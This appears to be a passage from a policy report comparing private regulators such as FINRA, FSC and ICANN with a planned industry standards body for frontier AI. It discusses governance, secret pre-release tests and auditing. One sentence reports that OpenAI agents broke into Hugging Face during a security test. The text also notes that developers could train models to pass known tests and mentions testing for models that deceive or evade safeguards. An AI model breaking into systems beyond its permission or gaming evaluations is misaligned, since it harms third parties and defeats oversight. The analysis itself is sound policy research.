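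Both sides' reasoning matters for FINRA, which also decides for itself which firms to investigate and charge. FINRA's legal position is somewhat safer because it can't sue in court to collect its fines. The losing parties in both horseracing cases asked the Supreme Court to review the decisions, and their petitions were still pending in September 2026. The federal government also wants the Fifth Circuit's decision overturned.

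### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, brought the leading case about FINRA itself. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA filed a complaint against Alpine in 2019, and in March 2022 a hearing panel found that the firm had misused customers' money, traded without permission and charged unfair prices. The panel ordered Alpine to repay more than $2.3 million, stop the violations and leave the industry.

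Alpine appealed within FINRA and in October 2022 also sued it. In April 2023, with the appeal still pending, FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm. FINRA said that Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and had taken more than $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions.

Alpine argued that if FINRA is private, it wields too much government power, and if it is part of the government, the president should have appointed its officers. A supervised SRO has to avoid both problems. Closer government control answers the first argument but strengthens the second, because courts consider who funds a body and chooses its board when deciding whether it is governmental. Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling Just Yet* reports that the trial court initially found FINRA private partly because the government neither funds it nor chooses its board.

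In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled narrowly for Alpine. It held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, but it let FINRA's proceeding against Alpine continue and largely avoided the wider constitutional questions (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025). FINRA then changed its rules so that the SEC reviews fast-track expulsions before they take effect. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

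The wider questions went back to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the whole suit on 23 April 2026. She ruled that FINRA is private and sufficiently subordinate to the SEC. According to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026), she also held that her court had no jurisdiction over the claim that firms facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury, and that this claim belongs in an appeals court. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal.

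Challenges based on the right to a jury may be the greater danger to FINRA. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the SEC can't use its in-house judges to fine people for fraud, because the accused have a right to a jury. FINRA's panels have no juries either. On 16 June 2026 the Sixth Circuit rejected an appeal by Eric Smith, a company owner who said FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. But the court also raised doubts about in-house trials, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). FINRA has so far kept all its powers except immediate expulsion, but no appeals court has settled whether they are constitutional as a whole.

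### Complaints from brokers and from investors

The brokers complain that FINRA acts as prosecutor and judge with too little outside control. Hoefer quotes an earlier article in the same newspaper that described SROs as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". Howell answers that the SEC can review nearly everything FINRA does. But the SEC mostly works from the record of FINRA's own proceedings, which is why Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers against FINRA, calls its review "symbolic at best" in Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. The law review article *Between Contract and Command* proposes that the SEC or a court decide the most severe cases, such as expulsions, from scratch. That seems sensible, since such cases end careers and are few enough for a second full hearing.

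Investors' advocates have the opposite complaint, that FINRA goes easy on the firms that pay for it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly made this criticism. Brad Bennett, who used to run FINRA's enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of fines he had once helped to impose. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", it labelled none, though the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. This evidence is weaker, because SLCG sells advice to securities litigation firms and one year is a short trial.

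SEC supervision protects brokers from harsh enforcement much better than it protects investors from lax enforcement. A firm that thinks FINRA has treated it too harshly can appeal to the SEC, but nobody can appeal a fine that is too small or an investigation that never started. ICANN's independent reviews leave a similar gap when ICANN neglects a duty it owes to everyone. The SEC can discipline FINRA for failing to enforce its rules, as it did with the NASD in 1996, but it acted in that case only after two academics drew attention to the problem. The Court's test in *Consumers' Research* doesn't close the gap either, because an agency that approves everything submitted to it can still pass.

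Thomas defends the model by arguing that public governors and a supervisor with real powers can check regulatory capture. He also argues that an SRO's board is now more independent than a federal agency, because the president can dismiss agency heads at will. FINRA's independence is still limited, however, because an SEC under White House control could rewrite its rules.

Cato argues that closer supervision, through extra approvals or appeals, makes a private regulator more accountable but also slower, and speed is one of the main reasons for having one. For AI, it proposes separating the functions that FINRA combines. Private bodies would write technical standards and conduct tests and audits, while public agencies would make or promptly review decisions to punish a company or exclude it from the market. This would address most of Alpine's complaint. It would do less to prevent a failure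 like the one over Madoff, which happened during routine inspections, because Cato would leave those inspections to private bodies.

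## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to found a private body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would write safety standards for frontier developers. They modeled it on FINRA, but their plan has no equivalent of the SEC, the government agency that oversees FINRA. As of early December 2026, the companies did not appear to have launched the authority or published any rules for it. Most of the known details come from unnamed sources in news reports.

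### Proposals in April and June

Mark Thomas made an early case for such a body, under a federal supervisor, in April 2026 in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

In early June President Trump signed an executive order that invited, but did not require, developers to let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

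OpenAI published its own policy paper that week in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the paper, explains that OpenAI wanted Congress to turn recent state AI laws into a federal law and then stop the states from making their own. OpenAI also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a public body in the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

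### Hassabis's essay

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on 14 July, calls on the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who let anyone download their models. Hassabis doesn't say how many seats each group would get, who would appoint the members or whether the big companies could hold a majority. The industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power.

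The body would also decide whom it regulates. It would choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The label could apply to open and closed models from any country. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

Suppose the threshold is 60 points and nine companies have models above it. A year later the body raises the threshold to 80, which only four companies reach, so the other five become exempt. This spares smaller companies the cost of a review, but a model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers is just as useful to the attacker after better models come out. Hassabis wants regular updates that keep pace with progress, which suggests the threshold would rise. The body could avoid the problem by keeping a fixed threshold for dangerous skills.

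At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, the same limit as in the June order. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests.

Companies would have a say in the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret from the companies, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first.

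Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies "if deemed necessary". Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were reliable or that a slowdown was necessary.

Both powers would probably need government backing. A private body can't ban a product on its own authority, and competitors that agree to delay their products risk an antitrust case.

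### How federal oversight dropped out

The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (Li Jia 李佳), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the American news site The Information, says the plan failed because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Hadas Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says only that the draft order had too little support inside the administration.

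According to Li, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The companies had wanted a federal role, so if Li is right, it would be unfair to say that they simply escaped supervision.

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies were in talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

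Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead "without government oversight". They hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027.

### What the plan keeps, drops and leaves open

OpenAI has confirmed only the first row of this table. The rest of the "Reported plan" column comes from unnamed people, mostly through The Information and outlets that summarised its story.

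| Subject | Hassabis's essay | Reported plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A self-regulatory body like FINRA | The same | Kept |
| Supervisor | Federal government | None | Dropped |
| Who defines a frontier model | The body, using benchmarks | The same | Kept |
| Testing before release | The body tests models, with federal help | Support for third-party tests, and possibly its own tests | Undecided |
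| Auditors | The body encourages a market in outside auditors | The authority sets their qualifications | Kept and extended |
| Incidents | Developers work with the body on serious flaws found after release | Rules for reporting safety and security incidents | Kept and extended |
| Compulsion | A pass becomes a condition of release in the US | No enforcement powers described | Unknown |
| Slowdown | The body could coordinate one | Not mentioned | Unknown |
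| Board | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Candidates for top posts, but no known division of seats | Undecided |
| Funding | Mostly industry | Not mentioned | Unknown |

The loss of the supervisor affects other rows too. Without a law or a government order, the authority can't require models to pass before release, even if its founders want it to. It could still expel a member or publish a bad result, and large customers might refuse to buy models that hadn't passed.

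The authority would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises about safety into specific practices. That could be its most useful early work, since an auditor can't check whether a company kept a promise to test a model "thoroughly" until someone defines the word.

The authority's relationship with CAISI is unsettled. Li reports that some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more, but they haven't agreed how to divide the work. The authority might fill a gap, but it might also let companies choose their examiner, and they would have reason to prefer the more lenient one.

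### Who would be in the room

The plan's input legitimacy looks weak so far. Three companies are designing a body that would set rules for their competitors as well as themselves. According to Li, the working group doesn't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-source developers, but they could come under the standards later if their models are capable enough. They might then face rules they had no part in writing. Hassabis's open-source seats would help with this, but nobody has reported whether the companies kept them.

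No one has reported seats for unions, consumer groups or foreign governments either. They have an interest in the body's standards because a model released in California is usually on sale in dozens of countries the same day. On 22 September, two days before The Information's report, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) asks who would choose the watchdogs. For now, a working group seems to be doing it. Li names several people under discussion for the posts of chief executive, chair and scientific adviser:

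- Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist
- Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that studies AI models
- Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation

Nobody had formally approached some of the candidates, and some may no longer be under consideration. But the companies have reportedly contacted Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Krishnan left the White House only in June.

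The list is politically varied and includes people with technical knowledge, which would help the authority gain acceptance in Washington, but it doesn't show whom these people would represent. Christiano's position also shows how hard it is to find experts without industry ties. FINRA's rule against business relationships would probably bar someone with a seat at OpenAI's foundation from serving as a public governor, although the role under discussion for Christiano is advisory.

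Funding could give the founders even more influence. Suppose the authority costs $90 million a year and the three founders split this equally. If it fails one founder's model and that founder leaves in protest, it loses $30 million, a third of its budget. FINRA doesn't have this problem because brokers can't leave and stay in business. The authority could reduce the risk by collecting several years' fees in advance, but nobody has reported how it would raise money.

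### Fast rules and secret tests

Very little is known about the authority's procedures. The companies haven't said whether it would publish drafts, take comments, explain its decisions or hear appeals. Most public information about the plan comes from leaks, which is a poor start for throughput legitimacy, though most organisations draft their founding documents in private.

Hassabis's timetable would make ordinary due process difficult, because the IASB's usual 120-day comment period is longer than the three months between test updates. The authority could still consult at length on its general rules, such as which dangers to test for and how to set thresholds, and then let its staff update individual tests within those rules.

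Outsiders can't fully judge a test they can't see, but publishing the questions would ruin it. Some questions about biological weapons might also be dangerous to publish. The authority could still release its methods, results and retired tests, and show the current ones to a few outside scientists.

A developer whose model failed would want to appeal, particularly once a pass became compulsory. People who thought a dangerous model had passed too easily would also need a way to object. Hassabis proposes neither an appeal nor an objection procedure in the essay, and the September reports don't mention one.

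### Results

The authority has no results yet, so its output legitimacy is unknown. Its coverage would be narrow at first, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic develop many of the models that worry people most. If they followed strict rules, they could reduce some of the risk even if Meta did not join.

Efficacy depends on whether the tests find dangers before release and whether the developer acts on them. A developer might submit a model, learn on day 20 that it helps users break into computer networks, and release it on day 30 anyway. Under a voluntary scheme, the standards body might only be able to complain. The September reports don't say whether it could publish its finding.

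The authority's success will also be hard to measure. If no AI system causes a disaster in 2027, the authority might deserve some credit, or the models might not have been dangerous enough to cause one. Smaller outcomes would be better evidence, such as how often developers delayed or changed a model after a test, and how many serious incidents involved models that had passed. The planned rules on incident reports could provide some of this evidence if the authority published the reports.

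### Objections from competitors and sceptics

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he says the disagreement is about who should write the rules, who can take part and who benefits.

Cohere competes with all three founders, so Gomez has an interest in saying this, but the worry is reasonable. A month's delay and a compliance team would cost Google very little compared with its revenue, but would hurt a start-up with one model and six months of cash much more. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models protects most start-ups, but only until they become serious competitors, and the founders would set the threshold.

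Other critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry association, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation without solving the problem.

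The campaign group ARI wants a federal regulator, rather than an industry body, to set the standards. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, which ARI published in August, proposes that the regulator first consider industry practice, government analysis and independent research. The regulator could raise the standards but never lower them. The government could also act against an imminent threat that the standards didn't cover, subject to quick court review.

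Zuckerberg and Huang oppose the plan from the other side. Huang has called predictions that AI could destroy humanity unscientific and irresponsible, and Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". If they are right, the authority would be an unnecessary burden. But a developer who doubts that AI could cause human extinction may still want a common test for cyberattacks. That risk had just become harder to dismiss after a break-in during one of OpenAI's own security tests, when, according to Li, a group of OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

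The public hasn't had much say in this argument. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, mention a poll for their newsletter, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. That suggests voters want restraint, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a private body imposing it.

### The case for starting without the government

Supporters can argue that a private body is better than none, and the slow pace in Congress is their best evidence. Even if Congress passed the bill that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until July 2028, 18 months later. A private authority that opened early in 2027 would have more than a year before then to develop tests, train staff and find out which rules work. A later regulator could take over the useful parts.

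This is close to Hassabis's plan, which starts with voluntary reviews and makes them mandatory later. It works only if that second step happens. A government that sees companies testing one another's models might decide that the problem is under control, and the companies would then have less to gain from a stricter law.

The founders don't claim that a private body is enough. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have also called for standards that keep people in control of AI. Companies that ask for regulation often want a version that suits them, and OpenAI's June proposal would have removed the states' power to go further. Still, Amodei's outline would let the government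 stop his own company's work, which is more than a company would need to offer just for good publicity.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Trump signed a different agreement with the heads or founders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text leaves open whether to turn these steps into law later.

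Zuckerberg and Huang signed this accord after opposing the standards body. The accord probably appealed to them because it requires less of them. Each company writes its own controls, and no shared organisation can tell Meta that its model has failed. The accord covers twice as many companies as the standards body but has much weaker rules, which is the trade-off between coverage and efficacy that Mena and Palazzo describe.

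The administration has since created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee the accord. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Ashley Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks and on how to keep models under control and hold someone accountable for them.

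*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the accord has no clear penalties and doesn't define the "critical areas" the controls should monitor.

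One of the planned authority's jobs is to decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer, but the companies must hire their auditors by the end of the year, and the authority might not exist by then. Each company will therefore choose and pay its own auditor without a common standard for the auditor's competence or independence. FSC's certifiers have a similar conflict of interest, but another organisation accredits them. If the authority opens in 2027, it may have to reject an auditor that one of its founders has already hired.

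### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues describe three bills before Congress, one still a discussion draft, that would give the Commerce Department a new AI regulator with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the government could limit how fast their capabilities grow |
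| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs a licence before it can release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The bills would affect the planned authority differently. Under MONITOR or FRONTIER, the authority might apply to become one of the verification organisations or write standards that they use, and a public regulator would oversee it. That would be close to the supervised body that Hassabis proposed in July. SAFE would give the government most of the work planned for the authority. Only SAFE has sponsors from both parties, but a single Republican sponsor doesn't make it likely to pass.

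## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the six established bodies with the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The Accord's row describes the original 2013 agreement.

| Body | Who votes | Who pays | Who can object | Who can overrule it | Who checks compliance | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | National standards bodies | National bodies; employers cover experts' time | National bodies, by comment, vote or appeal | No outside authority, but regulators can reject a standard | Commercial auditors, for some standards | Very wide use, but little evidence on effects |
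| FSC | Companies, environmental groups and social groups, with a third of the votes each | Companies pay their auditors; retailers have donated | Members, by proposing or blocking motions | The assembly of its members | Certifiers, which ASI accredits | Mixed: gains in some tropical regions, no detected effect in Mexico |
| IASB | Individual experts | Jurisdictions, buyers of its publications, accounting firms | Anyone, by comment | Governments that refuse to adopt a standard | Auditors and national regulators | Shares trade more easily, mainly where enforcement also improved |
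| ICANN | Directors from a nominating committee and participants' groups | Registries and registrars | Anyone whom a breach of its bylaws directly harms | Review panels, courts, or three to four of five participants' groups | ICANN, under its contracts | The root zone works, but ICANN has neglected some duties |
| Accord | Brands and unions, equally | Brands | Unions | Arbitrators, with courts to enforce their decisions | Independent inspectors | About 90% of the first repairs, by its own count |
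| FINRA | Public and industry governors | Member firms | Firms that it penalises | The SEC and federal courts | Its own examiners | Regular inspections, but it missed Stanford's fraud |
| Planned AI authority | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No government supervisor | Outside testers, and possibly its own | None yet |

In all six established bodies, the firms that follow the rules pay part of the cost, so industry money alone can't explain why some bodies are more independent than others. It matters more whether a firm can stop paying when it dislikes a decision. The IASB's corporate donors can stop, but brokers can't, and neither could the Accord's brands, which had signed a contract.

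The right to object mostly belongs to companies rather than to the people the rules protect. The Accord is the main exception, because its unions could take a brand to arbitration.

Many other schemes have the same gap. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by the non-profit MSI Integrity, reviews 40 multi-stakeholder bodies, including FSC, PEFC and the Fair Labor Association but none of the other five established bodies in the table. MSI Integrity spent a decade interviewing hundreds of people and analysing more than 1,500 pages of rules. It found that almost a third of the schemes had no procedure for complaints from people whose rights a company had violated. Of the 27 that had one, seven published the outcomes of specific complaints. Nearly all the schemes had both companies and campaign groups on their main board, but only 13 percent had members from the affected populations, such as farm workers.

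### Fair procedures

One explanation for the success of private rules is that people accept rules made by a fair procedure. FSC fits this explanation best. It had no results to show in 1993, but offering environmental groups a share of control gave them a reason to support it publicly. Dingwerth (2017), in *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*, adds that because FSC was a new kind of organisation, it had to work harder to justify making rules for others, which it did by stressing how democratic it was.

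The IASB fits the common pattern worst. Botzem and Dobusch (2012) report in *Standardization Cycles* that its decision-making group shrank from more than 50 people to 14 around 2001, shortly before its standards spread around the world. The smaller board consulted the public more, so procedure may still have helped. In October 2008, however, the board skipped public consultation, and the EU adopted the resulting amendment two days later.

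Fair procedures might also make companies more likely to follow a rule once they have accepted it. *Procedural Legitimacy and Private Transnational Governance* (Beisheim and Dingwerth, 2008) suggests three ways this could happen. Companies that help write a rule may come to see it as their own. Discussion may persuade them that the rule is reasonable. If the process is open, outsiders can more easily shame companies that break the rule.

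Researchers studied the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes guidelines for sustainability reports, to see whether taking part in writing rules creates commitment to them. If it does, the companies most involved in writing the guidelines should follow them most closely.

| Companies | Share that had registered a GRI report | Share of reports claiming the highest level of adherence |
|---|---|---|
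| All transnational companies | 1.7% | 15% of 1,966 |
| Fee-paying GRI members | 40% | 32% of 246 |
| Members of the group that drafted the 2002 indicators | 81% | 38% of 61 |
| Leaders of its subgroups | 71% | 43% of 14 |

The figures mostly rise with involvement, but companies that already cared about reporting were probably also more likely to volunteer. Beisheim and Dingwerth say the three groups of participants had similar attitudes to reporting, but they don't provide data on this. The 43 percent in the last row represents only six reports, and companies declared their own adherence. Beisheim and Dingwerth call the case a plausibility probe, which seems right.

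They also suggest that inclusion and discussion help a body gain acceptance, while transparency and accountability help it keep it. FSC's history is consistent with this. Giving environmental groups a share of control helped bring them in, but Greenpeace International still left when it concluded that FSC no longer protected forests.

Dingwerth argues that democratic justifications have become less central over time. Newer schemes for palm oil, cotton and sugar cane describe themselves as bringing together a supply chain or speeding up change, and emphasize equal representation less than FSC does. By the time these schemes started, private regulation was familiar and needed less defending. Private bodies had also moved into fields where governments already agreed on goals. The developers of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private set of rules for counting emissions, could present it as a contribution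 to the Kyoto climate treaty, so they mainly had to show expertise.

The evidence for this is fairly thin, because much of it comes from what schemes wrote about themselves. The Marine Stewardship Council, an early scheme for fisheries, still described its inclusiveness at length. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation on ISO, uses ISO's move into social subjects to argue that democratic justifications are becoming more essential for private bodies. Both arguments could be right, because ISO is moving into disputed subjects like those FSC started with, where engineering expertise is a weaker claim to authority.

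### Results

People may also accept private rules because the rules work, and ICANN is the best example. Nearly everyone on the internet benefits from having one shared list of domain endings, and governments that resented ICANN's contract with the US government kept using the list. Their continued use reflects the benefit of a single list and is only weak evidence that ICANN made good decisions about .xxx or .org.

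FINRA fits worst. Its predecessor kept its role after the Nasdaq pricing scandal, and brokers could hardly leave in protest, since membership was compulsory.

Good evidence on results also tends to arrive too late to explain why anyone accepted the rules. In 2002 the EU decided to use international accounting standards, but the main studies of their effect on share trading date from 2008 and 2013. FSC was more than 20 years old when researchers published the comparisons of certified and uncertified forests. Early supporters may have relied on rougher evidence, such as fewer protests outside their shops.

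Many schemes never produce good evidence. MSI Integrity found that only five of the 20 oldest schemes in its sample had, in the previous five years, directly measured their effects on the people they were supposed to protect. Schemes often cited the number of factories audited or countries covered instead.

MSI Integrity concludes that multi-stakeholder bodies are useful for learning and building trust but have failed to protect human rights. The lack of studies does not justify the claim of failure, because an effect that nobody has measured may still exist. MSI Integrity now promotes businesses that workers and communities own or govern, so it has some reason to judge the older model harshly. It also advises governments to treat the existence of a multi-stakeholder body as a sign that public regulation is missing. This advice is easier to accept because it makes sense even if the body does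 some good.

### Backing from states and large buyers

All six established bodies had powerful backers. Governments supported ISO, the IASB, ICANN and FINRA, and large buyers supported FSC and the Accord.

The IASB fits this explanation best because the order of events is clear. Its predecessor began issuing standards in the 1970s, but they didn't spread globally until more than 25 years later. Botzem and Dobusch attribute their spread largely to outside organisations that made the standards hard to avoid. Stock exchanges and banks required them, the World Bank made them a condition of loans, and the EU made them compulsory.

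ICANN fits the common pattern least well. American support put it in charge of the root zone but also turned other governments against the arrangement. Registries kept following ICANN's rules after the United States gave up its contract in 2016, because by then ICANN's authority depended far more on their need for the root zone than on the contract.

*Transnational Institution Building as Public-Private Interaction* (Botzem and Hofmann 2008) compares internet and accounting rules as cases in which public and private actors built institutions together. That description seems fairer than calling either a private achievement.

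Botzem and Dobusch also offer a way to combine the three explanations. They compared the accounting standards with Microsoft Windows, using earlier research and interviews with seven accounting standard-setters and 26 IT managers. In their account, broad participation can help a standard win its first adopters. Each new adopter makes the standard more useful to the others, because investors can compare more companies or because software firms write more programs for Windows. Once nearly everyone uses the standard, its makers no longer need broad participation and can reduce it. Microsoft, for example, ended its partnership with IBM after its own software had spread.

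The process can also reverse. After the financial crisis, critics demanded more accountability from the IASB, and it gained a supervisory body. But if Botzem and Dobusch are right, a rule-setter has the most reason to share power before it is established, so groups that want a vote should ask for one early.

Backing seems to best explain why most companies began to follow these rules. Procedure often matters because backers care about it. For example, the WTO's principles favour standards from an open process, and most English-speaking countries would enforce the accounting standards only if the board became independent. Results seem to have mattered less than either, except where the benefit was obvious to everyone, as with a working internet.

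### Competition and openness

Governments and competitors may also affect how open a private body is. Schleifer, Fiorini and Auld, in *Transparency in transnational governance*, studied 113 voluntary sustainability schemes using a database from the International Trade Centre. They distinguished "shallow" transparency, which covers a scheme's formal arrangements, from "deep" transparency, which lets outsiders see how the scheme works in practice. A scheme that lists the companies it has certified but keeps the audit reports secret is transparent only in the shallow sense.

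The researchers looked at four activities: governing the scheme, setting standards, checking compliance and settling disputes. Of the 113 schemes, 54 had no deep transparency in any of these, and only two had it in all four. The researchers then scored each scheme from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.33, and estimated how the score varied with several features at once.

| Feature of the scheme | Difference in score |
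|---|---|
| Public officials on the main decision-making body | +0.13 |
| Membership of the ISEAL Alliance, which sets codes of good practice for such schemes | +0.20 |
| About six more competing schemes for the same products and regions | −0.06 |
| Campaign groups on the main decision-making body | No significant difference |

In most fields with many competing schemes, the schemes were less open. Schleifer and colleagues suggest that competition for resources makes schemes less willing to share sensitive information. Competition can also lead schemes to become more open in order to win trust, as when PEFC improved its transparency in response to competition from FSC, but forestry seems to be unusual.

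The result for campaign groups is more surprising, since they usually demand openness. Groups inside a scheme may not want to expose it to criticism, or they may lack the power to get documents published. FSC gives campaigners a great deal of power but shows the full details of motions only to members, so lack of power can't be the whole explanation.

These are correlations, and causation could run the other way in some of them. Companies might respond to an unusually open scheme by founding several more secretive ones, in which case the openness came before the crowding. Schemes that were already open may also have been more willing to join ISEAL. Only about 15 of the 113 schemes had public officials on their main body, so the estimate for public officials depends on a small group.

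### What scandals added

Some of the mechanisms in the first table were part of the original design. Others came later, usually under pressure.

| Body | From the start | Added later | What forced the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| IASB | Independent experts and trustees | A board of public authorities; a ban on skipping consultation | Doubts about who oversaw the trustees, and the dispute over bank assets in 2008 |
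| ICANN | Oversight by the US government | Binding reviews; a power for participants to remove directors | The end of American oversight, for which participants wanted something in return |
| Accord | Union votes, published inspections and arbitration | A named institution for arbitration; seats for factory owners in Bangladesh | Problems with the first arbitration clause; lawsuits and a government threat to close the programme |
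| FINRA | An industry body under the SEC | At least half the board seats for outsiders; SEC review before fast-track expulsions | The Nasdaq pricing scandal; a court ruling in the Alpine case |

In two of these cases, reformers had a plan before the crisis that led to its adoption. Unions had drafted a binding safety agreement before Rana Plaza collapsed, and the accounting trustees had proposed their public oversight board before the dispute over bank assets. A crisis leaves little time for design, so reformers who already have a draft are in a much better position.

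Scandals led to change when someone with power over a private regulator demanded it. The SEC could discipline FINRA's predecessor, and the EU could refuse an accounting standard. No outsider has such power over FSC, and timber companies still choose and pay their own auditors despite repeated scandals.

Weak results can have a similar effect to a scandal. According to Beisheim and Dingwerth, the Marine Stewardship Council initially gave outside groups a smaller role than FSC did, and it set up a stakeholder council only when its certification scheme fell short of what it had expected.

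Giving more groups seats later doesn't always help the people whom the rules protect. In Bangladesh, factory owners and the government pushed for the change, and the owners' new seats reduced the unions' share of the votes.

### Missing failures and forced acceptance

Nearly all this evidence comes from schemes that survived. The six established bodies are all still operating in some form. Schleifer and colleagues included only schemes that were operating when they collected their data, and Botzem and Dobusch describe their two cases as success stories. Secretive schemes are also harder to study while they exist, which is one reason so much of the research is about FSC.

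Studying only the schemes that survived can produce badly wrong conclusions. Suppose that 60 schemes give campaigners a vote and 20 don't, and that ten of each kind survive. A researcher who studies only the 20 survivors will find that half give campaigners a vote, and may conclude that the vote makes no difference to survival. But half of the schemes without the vote survived, compared with only a sixth of those with it. Among real schemes the bias could run in the opposite direction, and nobody can tell which way it runs without records of the schemes that failed.

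The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety is a partial exception, because researchers have studied it in detail even though it has closed. But it closed on schedule, so we can learn little from it about why other schemes collapse.

Even complete records would show only which bodies people accepted. Internet registries and Bangladeshi factories accepted rules that they could hardly refuse. Acceptance is better evidence of a justified claim to make rules when people could easily have refused. The World Wide Fund for Nature could have left FSC, as Greenpeace International did, so its decision to stay is some evidence that FSC's claim is justified. But people more directly affected by the rules, such as villagers living next to certified plantations, or factory workers and small investors in other cases, have much less chance to refuse. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence that anyone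 had the right to make the rules.

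## Which of these mechanisms an AI safety body could adopt

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could write five of the mechanisms from the earlier cases into their planned authority's founding documents: balanced voting, open drafting, accreditation of auditors, outside review and binding contracts. A monitor made up of public authorities would require willing governments, and supervision by statute would require an act of Congress. The authority would also face problems that mostly didn't arise in timber and accounting, because it would have very few members, some of its findings would be secret, and its tests could go out of date within months.

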